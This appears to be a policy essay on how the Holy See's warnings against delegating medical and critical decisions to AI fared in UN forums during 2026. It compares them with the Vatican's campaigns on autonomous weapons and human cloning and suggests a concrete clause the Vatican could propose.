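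The information society resolution has 77 paragraphs, mostly on internet access, funding and the gap between men's and women's use of technology. It treats AI largely as something that poorer countries lack. The commission encourages partnerships to give them training, open models, data and computing power. It also welcomes two bodies that the General Assembly set up in August 2025: a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to manage AI. Neither resolution mentions medicine, bioethics or human oversight of AI.

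States' recorded disagreements were about other matters. According to the CSTD, Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on women's and girls' access to technology. Brazil objected to wording that makes technology transfer voluntary or subject to mutually agreed terms. The United States made a general statement, but the commission's report doesn't describe it.

Zhang (2026), the commission's chair, presented the results to the Economic and Social Council on 21 July in *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development*. He told the Council that participants feared AI would deepen the divides between and within countries, and that the commission wanted to link the governance of AI to training and access. He did not mention delegating decisions to AI. The Council had adopted the previous year's resolution on the information society in July of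 that year, but it is unclear whether it also adopted the two new drafts. Adoption would have given the texts more authority but, unless the Council rewrote them, would not have added a rule about who makes decisions.

### Why access came first

The commission works on science and technology for development, so its debate on AI was likely to be about access. The mix of speakers made this even more likely, since only three of the 12 countries that spoke were European and most of the others were developing countries with urgent needs.

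In its opening speech, UNCTAD projected that the world market for AI would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. A few countries and companies control most of the capacity to build AI. Governments still fighting hunger, malaria and tuberculosis can't afford the computers, electricity and specialists that advanced systems require.

That is why Brazil objected to the words "mutually agreed" in the language on technology transfer. If both sides must agree to the terms of a transfer, the company that owns the technology can name its price or refuse. The company's defenders would reply that nobody will invest in new technology if governments can force its owner to hand it over. Neither argument depends on who makes the decisions once a hospital has the software.

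A health minister with few doctors may well see a lack of AI as a greater danger than delegating decisions to it, because patients who never see a doctor have no doctor's decision for AI to replace. Countries that don't build or test AI also have to accept systems designed around patients elsewhere. Guterres acknowledges that rich countries have largely shaped the rules for AI so far, and that this has left gaps in knowledge of its effects in other countries.

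The argument is strong, but it proves less about medicine than it seems to. Penda's clinics in Nairobi had a cheap AI adviser with no proven effect on patients' health. Access to the tool was the easy part, but the clinics also needed staff who knew when to follow its advice and researchers who could measure the results.

Training people to question what AI produces would serve both the Holy See's aim and the developing countries'. A nurse who can recognise a bad recommendation makes AI safer and more useful. The commission's resolutions mention skills many times, but mainly those needed to build and use technology. Funding computing power alone would leave the same shortage of people who can question the results.

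### How the Holy See's message changed

On 7 May, at a UN forum on science and technology in New York, the Holy See Mission (2026) repeated the Vatican's advice not to depend too much on AI for decisions. It also asked for trustworthy, secure and transparent algorithms, and for education in how to use AI. Meeting these requests would help a doctor judge a program's advice, but would not reserve any decision for the doctor.

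Six weeks later, the UN's new scientific panel held its first discussion with governments, led by its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In a statement of 19 June, the Holy See Mission (2026) welcomed the panel and called a rigorous assessment of AI's benefits and risks "an act of responsibility". It also warned that technology was moving much faster than the rules and institutions meant to manage it. Supporting the panel was sensible for a delegation with no vote, because governments that don't share Catholic beliefs would still take seriously a scientific finding that people supervise AI badly.

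Balestrero returned to the subject on 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI* quotes his demand that "every critical choice made by an automated system" be subject to human oversight. This is weaker than his April position, when he objected to handing critical decisions to AI. The July wording allows machines to make some critical choices as long as people oversee them. An insulin pump that a nurse can override would meet that standard, and so would the later stages of Utah's prescription pilots, at least on paper.

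Other parts of the speech were firmer. Balestrero rejected "surrendering responsibility to an algorithm" and insisted that human decision-makers remain responsible at every stage (de Carvalho, 2026, *Holy See*). He also warned that the harm could grow if a few powerful companies controlled the technology. The two positions are compatible if a person can remain responsible for a choice the machine made. Whether that is fair depends on whether the person had a real chance to prevent that choice.

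The day after Balestrero's speech, the Vatican released a message from Leo XIV to the AI for Good summit, a UN event in the same city. Mercy World's *Pope on AI* (2026) quotes Leo as saying that reports of "the loss of human agency in critical areas" helped prompt his encyclical. This concern is close to the April warning, though Leo did not say there which areas he meant.

On 16 September, Cardinal Parolin, the Vatican's most senior diplomat, spoke at the Italian parliament about the pace and power of AI as a whole. A week earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* reports that he worried about countries that "want to go it alone" and called for common rules. He hoped that ethical reasoning lay behind the industry's calls for regulation.

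A week later, Cardinal Parolin told a UN meeting in New York that the world needed to "embrace the concept of limits", according to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*. He feared that those with the most money and technical skill would impose their own view of reality on everyone else. Orendain (2026), in *Vatican's top diplomat pushes 2-state solution, 'limits' on AI*, described this as a call to limit the pace of AI development. Parolin's quoted words are more general, so governments would have to work out what to limit and by how much.

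In July Balestrero was careful to say that governance did not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake". Parolin's speech doesn't contradict him, but the emphasis had changed. The Vatican was now asking for institutions and restraint, and the reports of these later speeches mention no special concern about medicine or bioethics. The broader message suited a wider audience, but it also meant that nobody was pressing governments on the question Balestrero had raised in April.

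### The Vatican's own commission on AI

On 3 May, Leo XIV approved a commission to bring together the Vatican bodies that deal with AI. *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026) gives seven bodies one representative each, including the departments for doctrine, culture and communication, and the academies for science and for bioethics. One of the seven coordinates the work for a year at a time, beginning with Cardinal Michael Czerny's department for human development.

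The commission's main task is to share information, including policies on the use of AI inside the Holy See. It does not negotiate with governments. The Secretariat of State, which runs the Vatican's diplomacy and employs Balestrero, is not one of its seven members. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026) reports that at the first meeting, on 17 June, members discussed listing existing projects, setting up a website and writing guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI.

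Those guidelines could matter more than they appear to, because the Holy See owns Bambino Gesù, a large children's hospital in Rome. If the guidelines covered the hospital, the Vatican would have to decide which tasks its doctors may leave to software, and whether an automatic insulin pump breaks the rule against delegating treatment. Its diplomats could then show other governments how the rule works in a hospital.

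### Calls for human control in November 2026

Guterres made two appeals in two days. In one, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, he asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

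The Barbados summit brought together two concerns that had been largely separate in Geneva. Participants asked for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of computer chips so that poorer countries could share computing power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A country that can test a system doesn't have to rely on the seller's assurances.

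The next day Guterres told the UN Security Council that "humans must always retain control over life-and-death decisions", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was speaking about war, and his examples were the choice of targets and the use of nuclear weapons, though taken literally his words would also cover intensive care. He said medicine had earned the public's trust because governments held its makers to account, and he wants the same standard for AI companies.

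Two weeks earlier, France and five other countries had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and promised outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

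Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, went further on 30 November, calling for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

Burnham mainly fears that AI will soon improve itself without human direction, which would be a way of delegating scientific decisions to it. If AI systems choose which experiments to run on the next AI systems, and people can't follow the reasons, then AI is deciding the course of a science that many others now depend on. This case fits the April warning better than most drug research does, because a mistake could be hard to reverse, though nothing in the summary of the warning suggests that Balestrero had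 it in mind.

The US government prefers to leave more of the oversight to AI companies. In September President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Companies know their systems best and can change their practices faster than diplomats can agree on a text. But they also profit from selling those systems, and the people affected, such as a hospital patient in Kano, have no say in the companies' agreements. An international framework without the United States, where several leading developers are based, would leave out much of the technology it was meant to govern.

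### What repetition has achieved on autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are the best test of the Holy See's influence, because it has opposed them at the UN since expert talks began in 2014. In September 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, its foreign minister, asked world leaders to pause such weapons while they negotiated an agreement. He also liked the idea of an international organisation to promote the peaceful use of AI (The Star, *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, 2023). Two years later, at the Security Council, he again asked for a moratorium and a binding treaty (Independent Catholic News, *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI*).

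By December 2024, much of the world agreed that autonomous weapons needed rules. That month, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on them and only three voted against. The Holy See can't claim this as its own achievement, because the Red Cross, campaign groups and dozens of governments had made similar arguments, and nobody can separate its influence from theirs. Its clearest advantage is access to leaders. Pope Francis argued against these weapons to the heads of the G7 in person, which few campaigners get to do.

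There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude one by 2026, and in November 2026 he was still asking them to begin negotiations. The expert talks in Geneva work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. Countries that expect to gain from the weapons have little reason to give them up. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to build more AI and autonomy into their planning and experiments, as Crux reported. Persistence has helped keep the subject on the agenda but has not changed the plans of the countries best able to build the weapons.

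Human cloning is a closer precedent for a warning about bioethics. The Holy See wanted a UN ban on all human cloning, including cloning embryos for research. Its allies included the United States, and Costa Rica proposed a text. Other countries wanted to ban only cloning to produce babies, and the two sides could not agree on a treaty. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Because the declaration was non-binding, countries that allowed research cloning could continue to do so.

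It should be easier for states to agree that humans should make medical decisions than to agree on either of these, because they wouldn't have to give up a weapon or accept the Catholic view of embryos. But this cause lacks the campaigners, expert talks and supportive governments that put the other two on the UN's agenda.

### From a warning to a clause

The Vatican's statements on AI can be criticized for offering moral guidance without policy steps. In his July speech, as reported, Balestrero called for oversight of every critical choice but did not say how to identify critical choices, who should oversee them or what happens when nobody does. Guterres opened the same meeting by urging governments to move from broad principles to practical implementation, according to Pax Christi International's *Governing AI in Geneva*.

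The Vatican has reasonable grounds for offering a general principle rather than a detailed plan. Bishops have no special knowledge of how to run a clinic or audit software, and a detailed plan from Rome would soon be out of date. A general principle can also win support from governments that would disagree on the details. A concrete proposal would not guarantee success either, since states have not acted on the one the Holy See made on autonomous weapons.

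A warning without a proposal is harder to defend in medicine, where even a short proposal would help. A government that is told only that delegating decisions to AI is a cause for deep concern can agree with the Holy See and change nothing. If the Holy See asked each government to publish a list of the treatment decisions that software may not make alone, officials would at least have to answer. Their list could be useful even if they disagreed about insulin pumps.

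The commission next meets from 19 to 23 April 2027, and members will hold informal talks on the science and technology resolution beforehand. The meeting's theme will be data governance, which could include what hospitals may let software do with patients' records. The information society resolution won't come up for review until 2028. The Holy See would need one of the 43 members to propose a clause and defend it in the talks.

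Some developing countries might see such a clause as one more condition that only rich countries can afford to meet. The Holy See could answer that objection by asking for money to train the nurses and clinical officers who would check the software. Brazil and others have long sought that kind of support, so they would find it much harder to oppose a clause that offered it than a warning alone.
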